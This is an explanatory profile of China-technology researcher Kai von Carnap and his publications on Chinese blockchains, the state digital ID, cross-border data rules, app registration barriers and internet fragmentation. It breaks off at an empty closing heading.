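# Kai von Carnap: research on Chinese technology and AI policy

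## Who is Kai von Carnap, and what has their work covered?

Kai von Carnap researches how the Chinese state uses and controls digital technology. Until autumn 2023 he was an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin research institute on contemporary China. From June 2024 to May 2026 he was an associate fellow of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a foreign-policy think tank also in Berlin. His publications cover the blockchains and digital identity systems that the Chinese state runs, the separation of China's internet from the rest of the world, and European-Chinese ties in artificial intelligence.

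Only one of his larger publications is about AI itself, and he wrote it with three colleagues. Most of the others cover things that AI policy depends on, above all data. *Fragmenting Cyberspace* (von Carnap, Hmaidi and colleagues, 2023), a MERICS report on the future of China's internet, describes how the Chinese government treats data as a "factor of production", encourages its circulation within the country partly to help industries such as AI, and restricts what may leave. For instance, a company operating self-driving cars in China has to map its data flows and consider who will receive the data.

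### Career

Von Carnap was writing for MERICS by April 26, 2019, the date of his earliest article in *Digital China*, the institute's dated list of its work on the subject. The date he joined is not public. He belonged to the Science, Technology and Innovation research team and worked on the relation between the Chinese party-state and information and communication technologies. By March 2023 he was also leading the institute's project on the future of the internet, a role MERICS mentioned when he appeared on its podcast. That project led to *Fragmenting Cyberspace*, whose contributors' page, from November 2023, already describes him as an independent researcher. His MERICS profile, *Kai von Carnap*, now lists him as "Former Analyst".

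MERICS published his report on access to information from China in February 2024, shortly after he left. He joined DGAP that June and worked in its Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology. According to *Kai von Carnap*, a DGAP staff page last updated in June 2026, he studied the intersection of private actors and state-led technology development in China there.

Von Carnap's DGAP fellowship overlapped with a post at the University of Trier, in western Germany, where he has been a research associate since October 2024. He is also pursuing a PhD there on global internet governance and the relationship between digital technologies and state power. These details appear on the website of IRDT, the university's institute for digital law, and on his author page at China Observers, a site for commentary about China. Both pages also list a fellowship at the BLOCS Lab of the Aletheia Research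 Institution. They still show the DGAP fellowship, which ended in May 2026, so they may be out of date, but they are the best evidence of what he has done since then. The biographies these institutions have published do not mention earlier degrees or how he came to the subject.

The Trier project, "Digital Sovereignty of Europe", is closer to AI regulation than most of his earlier work. Its members study the EU's rules for online platforms and AI. Some work on legal questions, such as whether the law requires labels on deepfakes. Others gather evidence on how people's opinions change under online influence, how companies carry out the new European rules, and how China reacts to those rules. The last two topics are grouped as the "competition of systems" on IRDT's *DigitS EU* page. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate supports the work through a research initiative that runs from 2024 to 2028.

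### MERICS, its funders and the Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private non-profit foundation, set up MERICS in Berlin in 2013, according to the foundation's *German government supports Deutsch-Türkische Jugendbrücke and MERICS* (2024). The foundation was the only funder until 2018. In 2019, the year of von Carnap's first known article, the institute began raising money from other public and private bodies, according to MERICS's *Advisory Board* page.

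Detailed annual figures for MERICS's funding start only in 2024, after he had left. *Transparency*, the institute's overview of its income, puts that year's budget at about 3.96 million euros, 52.6 percent of it from Stiftung Mercator. The German government decided the same year to contribute 500,000 euros annually, and the French and Japanese governments also support the institute's research. For 2025, the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026) lists about 2.14 million euros from Stiftung Mercator. It also lists between 150,001 and 160,000 euros from the British Foreign Office for two projects, one on China's clean-energy sector and one that MERICS describes only as internal and confidential.

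The German Foreign Office also funded *Fragmenting Cyberspace*. This matters because the report ends with recommendations to European governments, addressed partly to foreign ministries. MERICS states in the report that it accepts no funding from anyone who seeks to control its findings, and that the views are the authors' own. Nothing in the record contradicts that.

On March 22, 2021, China imposed sanctions on MERICS, along with three other entities and ten individuals in the EU. The targets also included five members of the European Parliament and the Parliament's Human Rights Subcommittee. The sanctions barred them from entering Chinese territory, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. China was retaliating for EU sanctions over the oppression of the Uyghur minority, as The Brussels Times reported in *China lifts sanctions against European Parliament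 members*.

In spring 2025, China lifted its sanctions on the five parliamentarians and the subcommittee. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (May 1, 2025) reports criticism that the restrictions on MERICS and on former members of the Parliament were still in force.

The sanctions began four days before MERICS published von Carnap's first long report on blockchain and remained in force for the rest of his time there. They probably made written sources more important. *Fragmenting Cyberspace* draws on regulations, public procurement documents and the sign-up requirements of Chinese apps, and the team held its workshops online. Researchers in Europe would use much of this material even without sanctions, but a sanctioned institute has fewer alternatives when a Chinese website starts blocking foreign visitors.

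### Four terms

Von Carnap and his co-authors often write of the "party-state", meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the state institutions it directs, treated as one system of rule. The term implies that the body that formally issues a rule may not be the one that decided on it. *The New Geopolitics of Online Identities* (von Carnap, 2025), a DGAP memo, covers China's new state-run system for verifying internet users' identities. Von Carnap traces the measures to six government bodies, only two of which he names, but he attributes the apparent aim of taking over identity checks from private platforms to the party-state.

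The two bodies he names come up repeatedly in his work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and internet services. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police and the state's identity records. In the new system, it also provides the app and the central database used for the checks.

"Cyber sovereignty" is the principle that each state should control the internet and data within its borders. China's State Council, the central government, listed it first among the basic principles in its November 2022 vision for cyberspace. Von Carnap and colleagues contrast this with the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which EU member states, the United States and 41 other governments have signed. The declaration mentions human rights in its opening sentence. Von Carnap and colleagues concede that the contrast is less sharp than it looks from the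 two texts. European states regulate the internet too, and one can see the EU's data-protection law as helping to fragment it. But they claim that China's barriers are more stringent and more pervasive.

### Publications and co-authors

Much of what von Carnap has written alone describes a pattern in which private companies build a service, the public adopts it, and the party-state then moves to run or replace it. *Unchaining Blockchain in China* (von Carnap, 2021), a slide primer, follows blockchain (a shared record of transactions kept on many computers, so that no single party can alter it unnoticed) "from Wild West cryptocurrencies to strategic technology". His November 2020 comment on China's digital money is titled *Technology control is changing hands*. His chapter of *Fragmenting Cyberspace* applies the pattern to the companies that own China's large apps. He does not assume that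 the state succeeds. In May 2023 he wrote about how few shoppers wanted to spend the digital yuan, and in the 2025 memo he warned that the new identity system could also attract few users.

The co-authored work is harder to attribute, but *Fragmenting Cyberspace* has a byline for each chapter. Von Carnap wrote the chapter on web applications alone, the one on data flows with Rebecca Arcesati, and the one on internet protocols with Antonia Hmaidi. Hmaidi and Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau wrote the fourth chapter, on hardware.

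Hmaidi was von Carnap's most frequent co-author in 2023. *Fragmenting network protocols*, which they published that February, urged Europe to stop IPv6+ from becoming a standard. IPv6+ is a Chinese system for routing internet traffic that lets the sender tell the network provider what type of content a data packet holds and which route it should take. They see this as a threat to net neutrality, the equal treatment of all traffic. Two months later they published an opinion piece on TikTok. Arcesati had already worked with von Carnap on a 2020 report about China's digital platforms. Wendy Chang joined Arcesati, Hmaidi and von Carnap for one publication, the November 2023 report on AI. All four colleagues remain at MERICS, according to a later version of its *Digital China* page, which lists Arcesati and Hmaidi as co-leads of a research program, Groenewegen-Lau as a lead analyst and Chang as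 a senior analyst.

Von Carnap also co-wrote a 2020 study with Katja Drinhausen and Kristin Shi-Kupfer on how China used data to manage Covid-19. MERICS includes the study in a list of its publications. The accompanying press release described China's approach as "a useful example, but no paradigm for Europe".

The main publications, with some of the shorter comments, are these:

| Date | Title | Authors | Subject |
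|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2019 | *Worried about Huawei? Then worry about Chinese blockchains, too* | von Carnap | Comment on Chinese blockchains as a concern for Europe |
| March 19, 2020 | *China's fight against COVID-19* | von Carnap | Comment on digital tools in the pandemic |
| May 29, 2020 | *China's digital platform economy* | Arcesati, Holzmann, Shi-Kupfer, von Carnap, Wessling | Report on platforms and the digitization of industry |
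| June 24, 2020 | *Tracing. Testing. Tweaking.* | von Carnap, Drinhausen, Shi-Kupfer | Report on data-driven management of Covid-19 |
| November 9, 2020 | *Technology control is changing hands* | von Carnap | Comment on China's digital money |
| March 2021 | *Unchaining Blockchain in China* | von Carnap | Slide primer on the technology and its place in China |
| March 26, 2021 | *China sets hopes on blockchain to close cyber security gaps* | von Carnap | Report on blockchain as a security technology |
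| July 8, 2022 | *Beijing's watchful eye on all data flowing in and out of China* | von Carnap | Comment on control of cross-border data |
| February 21, 2023 | *Fragmenting the internet* | von Carnap | Comment on barriers at China's digital border and inside it |
| February 24, 2023 | *Fragmenting network protocols* | Hmaidi and von Carnap | Comment on IPv6+ |
| April 26, 2023 | *Europe should regulate TikTok, not ban it* | von Carnap, Hmaidi | Opinion piece |
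| May 5, 2023 | *The digital yuan struggles to find Chinese shoppers willing to spend it* | von Carnap | Comment on weak demand for the state's digital currency |
| November 16, 2023 | *AI entanglements* | Arcesati, Chang, Hmaidi, von Carnap | Report on European-Chinese collaboration in AI |
| November 30, 2023 | *Fragmenting Cyberspace* | von Carnap and colleagues | Report on China and the splitting of the internet |
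| February 15, 2024 | *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* | von Carnap | Report on foreign access to Chinese sources |
| October 15, 2025 | *The New Geopolitics of Online Identities* | von Carnap | DGAP memo on digital identity in China and Europe |

The team finished most of its research for *Fragmenting Cyberspace* in December 2022, eleven months before the report came out, but later added some newer developments, such as the Chinese government's August 2023 measures to ease data transfers for selected companies.

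### Talks and press

German news outlets featured von Carnap in their coverage of Chinese technology in 2020. On April 26, he appeared in a piece by the broadcaster n-tv on whether China was leading the technological response to the pandemic. On August 7, as President Trump moved to ban transactions with TikTok, he appeared on the radio station Deutschlandfunk Kultur and in an article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on how dangerous the app was.

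On December 15 of that year he gave the keynote at an online event on blockchain, transparency and corruption. The University of Trier's flyer, *The Two Horns of a Blockchain Dilemma* (2020), lists the event's central question as whether China's leaders had really found a compromise between central political control and software built to be decentralized. Yu Maoyuan, of the Frankfurt branch of China Construction Bank, and the lawyer Daniel Graewe also spoke.

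The MERICS podcast of March 31, 2023, hosted by Johannes Heller-John, was about the fragmentation of the internet. Its premise was that China is pushing for a version of the internet that suits central control and national sovereignty, and that several internets could come to coexist.

By then von Carnap was also arguing for particular policies. In their April 2023 piece on TikTok, he and Hmaidi supported regulating the app and opposed banning it. *Fragmenting Cyberspace*, published that November, makes similar recommendations. It describes the EU's two main laws on digital platforms as focused on American companies, and asks the EU to review whether those laws can also deal with Chinese "super-apps", which combine many services in one program.

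## Why does the Chinese state build its own blockchains and digital IDs?

In two studies he wrote alone, von Carnap argues, roughly, that China has a real security problem with leaked data and that the party-state wants a remedy it can control. In January 2020, the state-owned operator China Telecom lost 200 million phone numbers. A month later, 538 million accounts from the microblogging service Weibo turned up on the dark web. *China sets hopes on blockchain to close cyber security gaps* treats the government's interest in the technology largely as a response to such weaknesses. His memo on digital identity, written four and a half years later, describes a similar combination of security and state control.

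### From cryptocurrency to state project

A blockchain groups transactions into blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its block's fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the next block, so the other computers in the network can detect the change. Anyone may join the network of Bitcoin, the cryptocurrency that made the technology known. Computers validate new transactions in return for coins, which is called mining, and no bank or other authority has to clear a payment.

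Companies and governments mostly use "permissioned" blockchains, in which an operator decides who may take part. These systems need no coins, because their members have other reasons to run them. In his 2021 primer, von Carnap notes that some people deny that these systems are blockchains, because they centralize the data again. The Chinese state came to support permissioned blockchains after two earlier phases.

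From 2013 to 2017, private investors and founders drove blockchain activity in China. Regulators barred banks from holding Bitcoin in December 2013 but let the public keep trading it. Chinese savers had rising incomes and few places to invest. They could move only 50,000 dollars a year abroad, but this limit did not apply to Bitcoin. Between 2014 and 2016, trades in yuan made up 50 to 99 percent of daily Bitcoin transactions.

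In September 2017, China's central bank and other regulators banned cryptocurrency trading and "initial coin offerings", in which startups raise money by selling new coins. Many exchanges suddenly closed, and many startups moved abroad. Large technology companies took the startups' place with blockchains that had no cryptocurrency, such as Xuperchain, from the search company Baidu.

In a speech on October 24, 2019, President Xi Jinping called blockchain "an important breakthrough for indigenous innovation of core technologies", and state adoption followed. Von Carnap takes the wording as a sign that the leadership now saw blockchain as a way to depend less on foreign technology. Government services rose from 6 percent of new blockchain projects in 2019 to 29 percent in the first half of 2020, though the second figure comes from only 146 official projects.

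Two of his examples show that officials wanted to share records between institutions and reduce paperwork. Hangzhou launched a blockchain platform for its internet court in 2018, and the platform verified two billion transactions within months. It grew into a network through which 22 institutions, including the internet courts of Beijing and Guangzhou, exchange records across regions and departments. In April 2020, Beijing's Haidian district put 1,621 documents related to government services on a local blockchain, so that residents no longer had to submit paper copies. The district also merged data from several authorities, including identity cards, residence permits, marriage and divorce certificates, and tax credit ratings.

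In both cases the state spreads records among its own offices and keeps outsiders from running the network. Von Carnap calls this partial decentralization. He argues that it gives China more enforceable authority over its part of the internet, although many people had expected blockchain to weaken that authority.

### The central point of failure

Private blockchains fared worse, and this is the main argument of the 2021 article. It starts from rules on blockchain services that China passed in January 2019:

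1. Companies must register their blockchain services, and every later update, with the CAC, which also inspects them.
2. They must record user data and keep it for up to six months, which ends anonymity.
3. They answer for content that endangers national security or disturbs social order, terms that the rules do not define precisely. They therefore need a way to inspect and change what their blockchains hold. The technology group Alibaba has developed a patent for such "administrative intervention".
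4. They must be ready to give the CAC user data and details of how their systems work.

A blockchain is supposed to remove the central point of failure, the single part whose breakdown or capture compromises the whole system. Von Carnap concludes that the powers of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reintroduce one.

The argument is more convincing about tampering than about breakdown. The data stay on the companies' computers, so a failure at the CAC would not stop a registered blockchain. But if a company can rewrite its records for a regulator, it can also rewrite them for its own benefit, and so can an attacker who steals its access. The rules also harm a permissioned blockchain less than an open one, because its users already have to trust an operator.

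In practice the CAC reached only part of the industry. By February 2020, 1,015 projects had registered. The primer compares this with about 100,000 blockchain companies in a commercial database, but the implied coverage of 1 percent is too low because many of those companies had closed or did not really use the technology. Von Carnap's finding that regulation was effective only in Beijing and Shanghai is better evidence that the CAC was struggling to keep up.

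### A network in two halves

The state also built its own network, the Blockchain-based Service Network (BSN), which launched in April 2020 and rents out cheap computing infrastructure on which others can build blockchain applications. According to DigiChina (2021), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, a government think tank leads the association that governs the BSN. The state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the payments company China UnionPay are partners, and the startup Red Date Technology designed the network. Red Date can censor or delete blockchains that break the rules, and users have to prove their identity to the operator. The BSN's design thus includes control that the 2019 rules imposed on private companies.

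The BSN soon ran into a legal problem because every full participant in a blockchain holds a copy of the records, while Chinese law requires certain data to stay in the country. Von Carnap concluded that this prevented a Chinese blockchain from communicating with the open international ones. The operators therefore split the network into BSN-China and BSN-International. DigiChina found that the two were physically separate by July 2021. The Chinese version ran on domestic cloud services, and the international one used Amazon data centers in Hong Kong, California and Paris.

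The network has grown abroad despite the split. DigiChina counted seven foreign cities with BSN nodes, the data centers that give access to the network. By early 2025 there were nodes in more than 20 countries, according to *China's Blockchain Playbook*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that Chinese law could force the operators to hand over data from these nodes, but cites no case of this happening.

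The police ministry, the MPS, also used the BSN to check identities. The trade news site Biometric Update reported that the MPS and the BSN built RealDID, a blockchain-based real-name system, on top of an older MPS identity service. The Digital ID now has to compete with several systems, including RealDID.

### One login with the Digital ID

National policy has required Chinese internet companies to verify their users' real identities since 2012, according to ARTICLE 19 (2025), which campaigns for freedom of expression. Each platform therefore collected names and identity numbers. The Digital ID, in force since July 15, 2025, lets the state verify users' identities instead.

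Tsinghua University in Beijing accepts the government's digital ID for student and staff accounts, and its user guide, *实名认证功能使用说明*, explains the procedure. The user installs the government's app on a phone with a short-range radio chip and applies once with an identity document. To link the university account, the user scans a code and passes a face check by blinking, turning the head and opening the mouth. For later logins, the user scans a code on the login page and ticks a consent box in the app.

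The user now holds an "Online Number" and an "Online Certificate". The number is a string of ten letters and digits that does not reveal the person's birthplace, age or sex. It never changes, as the Tsinghua professor Zheng Fang explains in *什么是国家网络身份认证?*, a Chinese guide to the system. The certificate is an encrypted credential on the phone, which the app can display as a scannable code.

The platform normally receives only a pass-or-fail result from the check. The ministry's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which created the system, bars the platform from then asking for the user's name or identity number unless the user agrees or another law provides otherwise. If a law requires the platform to keep identity details, the state system passes on only the minimum, with the user's consent.

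The state can still connect the number to the person. Every check goes through a central database, so von Carnap calls the interactions "always state-resolvable", although the MPS says the system cannot track users. The measures also have loopholes. The operator needs users' consent to use the data for other purposes unless another law allows it, and it need not tell users how it handles their data where the law requires secrecy.

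It is less clear how much the state gains from this. A login check does not reveal what someone goes on to read or write, and the authorities could already ask a platform who was behind an account. But they no longer have to ask each company separately, and this is what worries the NGOs von Carnap cites, which warn about surveillance across platforms.

### The government's case

The ministry's *关于起草《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法（征求意见稿）》的说明* (2024) justifies the digital ID on the grounds that platforms were using the real-name rules as a pretext to collect more personal data than they needed, and that a state service would make most of that collection unnecessary. Fewer copies of people's details would mean fewer leaks and less material for the fraudsters who take billions from Chinese victims every year. Zheng adds, in the *Yangcheng Evening News* explainer *什么是网号、网证？* (2026), that each check is valid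 only once, so a thief gains nothing by copying it.

The service is free and officially voluntary. Platforms must treat people who verify their identity in other ways the same as those who use the service, and government departments must keep other methods available.

Von Carnap accepts much of this. He calls passing on as little data as possible sound security practice and says that the Digital ID gives people more control over their data when they deal with private platforms. He leaves open whether fraud prevention was only a pretext. The government's case is good with regard to companies, but it does little to reassure someone worried about the police, since the same ministry runs the database and helps enforce the limits on its use.

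### Three obstacles, a year later

In October 2025 von Carnap expected the system to have trouble spreading. He put it at about 6 million active users, less than 0.5 percent of the population. That number was already old, since Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* shows that the MPS had announced a matching figure in May, before the official launch, for people who had activated an ID.

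By July 2026, 40 million people had obtained a digital ID, according to Hangzhou.com.cn's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), which reprints a ministry statement. That is nearly seven times the earlier figure, but still under 4 percent of the 1.125 billion internet users in Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). Use has been light, with the ministry reporting 280 million checks in total, or about seven per person.

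He named competition from other identity systems, including several of the state's own, as one obstacle. The MPS's older service, the Cyber Trust Identity, was handling around 15 million checks a day by 2020, while the Digital ID still averages less than a million. But more than 530 apps and websites now accept the Digital ID, including WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state-owned banks. Some officials had called for making it compulsory, but the government has so far chosen gentler pressure, and 25 laws, rules and policy documents now mention the service.

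Von Carnap also drew a lesson from the digital yuan, the central bank's electronic currency, which had been in pilot projects since 2019. Despite subsidies and heavy marketing, people kept paying with Alipay and WeChat Pay because the state's version offered them nothing new. In September 2026, people and businesses made 99.67 million digital yuan transactions worth 1.87 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). The value had risen 123 percent in a year but the number of transactions only 12 percent, so the average payment had roughly doubled to nearly 19,000 yuan. The growth therefore probably came from large transfers rather than from shoppers.

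In January 2026 the central bank made the digital yuan a form of bank deposit, and balances in real-name wallets now earn interest, according to China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026). A deputy governor said the change also addresses commercial banks' fear of losing deposits to digital cash. The interest gives users the kind of new benefit von Carnap found missing, but the September figures do not yet show a large increase in everyday payments.

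The remaining obstacle he identified was a conflict with the government's own economic plans. China wants companies to share and trade data, but a platform that receives only a "pass" or "fail" result has less data to sell.

In November 2026, the CAC and ten other bodies issued rules that address both this conflict and the competition between systems (China.com.cn, *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知*, 2026). The rules combine the two technologies that von Carnap had studied separately. From March 2027, people will be able to apply for a "distributed digital identity" on a national blockchain, and the police will confirm who they are through channels that include the Digital ID. The rules encourage links with existing identity systems in tax, transport, customs and the digital yuan. They also encourage platforms to use the new identity to get people's permission to share data, which would let data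 markets grow without every platform storing identity numbers. Another article extends the idea to AI agents.

An operator authorized by the CAC will run the blockchain, vet credential issuers and review how others use the credentials, although users officially manage their own identity information. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), a statement by an advocacy network, objects that the state keeps control at every stage, that the identifiers are permanent and that the rules provide no independent oversight. The network fears that the authorities could more easily connect a person's money, movements and online activity. Von Carnap's 2021 criticism of private blockchains also applies here, though this system has a central point from the start.

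### The European alternative

The EU is introducing a digital identity wallet, an app that lets people prove who they are and store documents such as driving licenses. Like China's Digital ID, it is voluntary, and people can still use other methods. The main difference is that in China one ministry runs both the app and the database, while the EU sets standards and its member states certify and supervise the wallets. Users of the EU wallet can also see which data they disclose.

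Von Carnap regards the EU's common framework with national implementation as an advantage, because it can adapt to different legal systems and makes strong privacy guarantees easier to build in. Implementation has been slow so far. Member states have until December 24, 2026 to offer a wallet, and only three had done so by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). A Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the European Commission was still working on certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

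The European wallet's privacy advantage is also uncertain. Digital rights groups said in Euronews's *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track. SolidLab Vlaanderen's technical study *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) concludes that the design does not deliver the promised gains in control and privacy.

These criticisms support von Carnap's recommendation that member states closely supervise the companies that request data from wallets, such as TikTok, AliExpress and X. These companies must join a national register, but certificates that specify which data they may request are optional. A platform could therefore request too much data, build profiles of its users or send the data abroad. He wants Germany to vet companies strictly, make its register transparent and quickly remove companies that misuse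 the system.

He also recommends that the European Commission decide how to treat identities from outside the EU, which it currently has no mechanism to recognize or reject. It could test a way of certifying which issuers of identity documents to trust, and rules for when and how personal identification data may be shared. When he wrote this, Chinese authorities were already running pilots with Singapore and Hong Kong, but the Digital ID was open only to holders of identity documents that China recognizes. The November 2026 rules go further by encouraging Chinese providers to arrange mutual recognition with foreign ones and letting foreign companies apply for a Chinese digital identity using documents from a notary or law firm in their home country. European companies may be able to get a Chinese identity before most EU countries have a working wallet.

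## How is China separating its internet and its information from the rest of the world?

Identity checks also limit who can use Chinese websites from abroad, because many sites accept only people with a Chinese phone number. In *Fragmenting Cyberspace*, von Carnap and colleagues treat this as one part of a wider separation, which they look for in data flows, apps, hardware and protocols (the rules machines use to exchange data).

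Their analysis depends on how hard a barrier is to remove. Some barriers change what people in one region can see but leave the network intact. Censors who block the address of the *New York Times*, for example, can easily unblock it. Deeper fragmentation changes the standards, governance rules or routing that connections rely on, so that devices no longer work together, and is much harder to reverse. The team argues that China has begun to move from blocking toward incompatibility, but calls the deeper fragmentation "relatively modest" so far.

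### The data island

Von Carnap and Arcesati give two reasons why the Chinese state treats data as a strategic asset. Its leaders fear what foreigners could do with the data, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance strengthened that fear. They also want economic growth, so they class data as a factor of production, alongside land and labor. Unlike oil, data do not run out, so many companies can use the same data repeatedly. The state has good reason not to close the border to data completely, since China and Hong Kong accounted for 23 percent of the world's cross-border data traffic in 2019.

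The authors' image for this is an island whose government controls which ships come and, above all, which ones go. Mapping and genetic data have to stay, while much else can leave with approval. Three laws set the main rules:

- The Cybersecurity Law (in force since June 2017) covers operators of "critical information infrastructure", in industries such as telecoms, energy and finance. They must store personal information and "important data" in China and pass a security assessment before exporting them.
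- The Data Security Law (September 2021) provides for export controls and adds a stricter category, "national core data". It also obliges companies and citizens to give the authorities data on request.
- The Personal Information Protection Law (November 2021) extends data localization, the duty to store data in the country, to anyone who handles personal information above certain thresholds. It lists four ways to get permission for an export.

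In 2023, a company first had to determine whether it was exporting data, which included storing data overseas or letting a colleague abroad open a file held in China. The company then had to classify the data and do its own risk assessment of the transfer. A CAC assessment was also compulsory for infrastructure operators, for important data, and for personal information on at least 100,000 people or sensitive information, such as health or bank records, on at least 10,000. The CAC could require an assessment in other cases too. Companies below these thresholds could use a standard contract or obtain a certificate.

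The hardest step was identifying "important data." The official definition is very broad, covering anything whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Many European companies responded by running a separate data system for China, at considerable cost. BMW and Tesla opened local storage facilities.

### Easier exports since 2024

The CAC had proposed looser rules when the report came out, and it adopted them later, on March 22, 2024. Companies no longer have to submit data for assessment as "important" unless an authority has told them it is important or has publicly classified it as such, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024). The regulation, *促进和规范数据跨境流动规定*, also exempts trade, transport, academic cooperation, manufacturing and marketing data that includes no personal information or important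 data. A company that exports ordinary personal information on between 100,000 and 1 million people in a year now needs only a contract or certificate, according to Deloitte's *Cross-border data flow regulations*.

The CAC said it wanted to improve the business environment and stabilize foreign investment, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New Era of Regulation for Cross-Border Transfers in China*. It also let free-trade zones draw up "negative lists" of the data that still need a security assessment, contract or certificate. Shanghai officials said their list was meant to protect national data security and personal information while adapting to international trade rules (Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's *《中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）》答记者问*). The city expanded its list in 2026, which made compliance easier for foreign companies, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai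 Data Export Negative List* (2026). How much a company gains from such lists depends on its industry and the data it holds, according to China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026).

Von Carnap and Arcesati had expected the system to depend more on who exported data, and from where, than on the type of data. The free-trade zones partly confirm this. But the national rules of 2024 depend mainly on the type and amount of data, which companies can plan for more easily than official favor.

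There is less uncertainty about important data than before, but some remains. Official classifications are still patchy, so a company can export such data without realizing it, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The guide describes data on critical minerals and key technology components as especially likely to count as important. In the same guide, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) expect tougher enforcement. In July 2026, China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) reported that the travel company Ctrip had been fined 10 million yuan for illegally exporting personal data.

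The EU and China set up a channel in 2024 to discuss data transfers. Two years later, the National Board of Trade Sweden, a government agency, still found data flows between them limited and thought improvement unlikely (*Improvements to EU–China data flows unlikely*, 2026). The island comparison has therefore held up well. Ordinary business data now leave China more easily, but the state still decides which data qualify.

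### Apps that want a Chinese phone number

In the chapter on apps, which von Carnap wrote alone, von Carnap describes the state removing barriers inside China while new ones go up around it. China's large platforms had grown into "walled gardens" that blocked links to rivals, so users passed on screenshots instead, and search engines could not find most of the content. Regulators then made the platforms accept links to competitors, banned contracts that tied sellers to one platform, and forbade algorithms that restrict information from other services. Platforms still allow only links on an approved list, and much of their content remains unsearchable, which helps the censors.

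For foreigners, access got harder. The CAC enforced the old real-name rules more strictly after 2017, and in 2021 it made a phone number the minimum requirement for registering with 39 types of app. Von Carnap calls the result a "fortified courtyard". Tests of 18 popular services showed which countries' phone numbers they accepted:

| Phone numbers accepted | Services |
|---|---|
| China only | Douyin, Kuaishou, Aiqicha, Qichacha, Tianyancha, CNKI |
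| Up to 100 countries | JD.com, Weibo |
| 100 to 200 countries | Taobao, WeChat, Zhihu, WeChat Pay, QQ |
| More than 200 countries | Bilibili, Xiaohongshu, Alipay, Ctrip, Qunar |

None of the 18 services let people register with only an email address. Those that accept only Chinese phone numbers include three company databases and CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, so the restrictions affect researchers and investors more than tourists. The travel sites Ctrip and Qunar, which can earn money from foreign customers, are among the most open.

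These tests are good evidence that foreigners are shut out, but weaker evidence that the government planned it. The laws do not distinguish between Chinese and foreign users, and companies seem to decide case by case which numbers to accept. Von Carnap thinks the likely aim is to prevent espionage, but acknowledges that no one had studied the pattern systematically. Some companies may find it too much trouble to verify foreign users.

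WeChat shows how commercial barriers can become technical ones. In 2017 it introduced "mini programs", small apps that run inside WeChat without installation. They reached 350 million daily users in little more than a year. Developers have to write them in WeChat's own language, which is based on JavaScript, the standard language of websites, but incompatible with it. Huawei and other Chinese phone makers responded with "quick apps", which use standard web languages but need a special app store that does not run on iPhones. Von Carnap notes that Apple and Google build closed systems too. WeChat differs in combining its own technology with restrictive registration and features that vary with the user's location.

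New barriers have also appeared inside China. Henan province has run its own censorship system, which sometimes blocked ten times more websites than the national one, according to The Independent's *Researchers warn of alarming rise in China's regional internet censorship*. People in different provinces may therefore see different parts of the internet.

### New IP and IPv6+

The chapter on protocols, written with Hmaidi, covers the changes that would be hardest to undo. The internet runs on two standards, TCP and IP, which carry any kind of data between any devices. Huawei and Chinese state bodies have developed alternatives that sort traffic by type, including IPv6+. They presented another, New IP, at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. IPv6+ builds on IPv6, the newer address system that the world is adopting because the old one has run out of addresses.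 China's support for IPv6 abroad therefore also makes it easier to introduce IPv6+ there.

An operator could use such a system to give a factory's machines a faster and more secure connection, and Western engineers are working on similar ideas for industry. But a government could use it to speed up approved content and slow down the rest. Internet providers could also charge a video service for the traffic it sends.

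Standards bodies matter because manufacturers build equipment to common standards, and a feature written into one can spread to networks everywhere. China wants governments to set these standards at the ITU. Much of the work now happens in the Internet Engineering Task Force, where companies and independent engineers also take part. Hmaidi and von Carnap fear that governments alone would lack the expertise. They also find Chinese proposals increasingly hard to interpret. For example, they read one proposal's mention of a "flattened network" that would cut carbon emissions as a veiled reference to IPv6+.

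So far these efforts have had little success internationally. Concerns about compatibility stalled New IP at the ITU, though parts of it reappeared in other proposals. Some networks in South Africa have begun to adopt IPv6+, but the authors call it experimental and unlikely to become dominant.

Encryption is a better example of incompatibility that already exists. Newer privacy technology hides the name of the website a person is visiting. China's filters can't block selectively without that name, so they block every connection that hides it, in both directions. As a result, people who use the technology cannot reach Chinese sites.

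### Advice to Europe

The report recommends that European governments press Beijing for a clearer definition of important data and better foreign access to Chinese platforms. It suggests a joint EU task force to identify which Chinese technology companies handle sensitive data in Europe. On protocols, it recommends compiling a dictionary of Chinese technical terms and helping small companies and NGOs attend standards meetings. For hardware, it raises the possibility of a 30 percent limit on equipment from any one country, but acknowledges that this would be hard to meet in the short term.

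They concede that EU privacy law can split the internet, and they say that Europe does not want unity "at all cost". They also criticize the secrecy around a European plan to make large platforms help pay for networks. European telecoms companies had lobbied for the plan, which resembles the charges that the authors worry about in the Chinese protocols.

Another recommendation is to archive Chinese web pages before they disappear. The next MERICS report on the subject measured how often that happens.

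### What outsiders can still read

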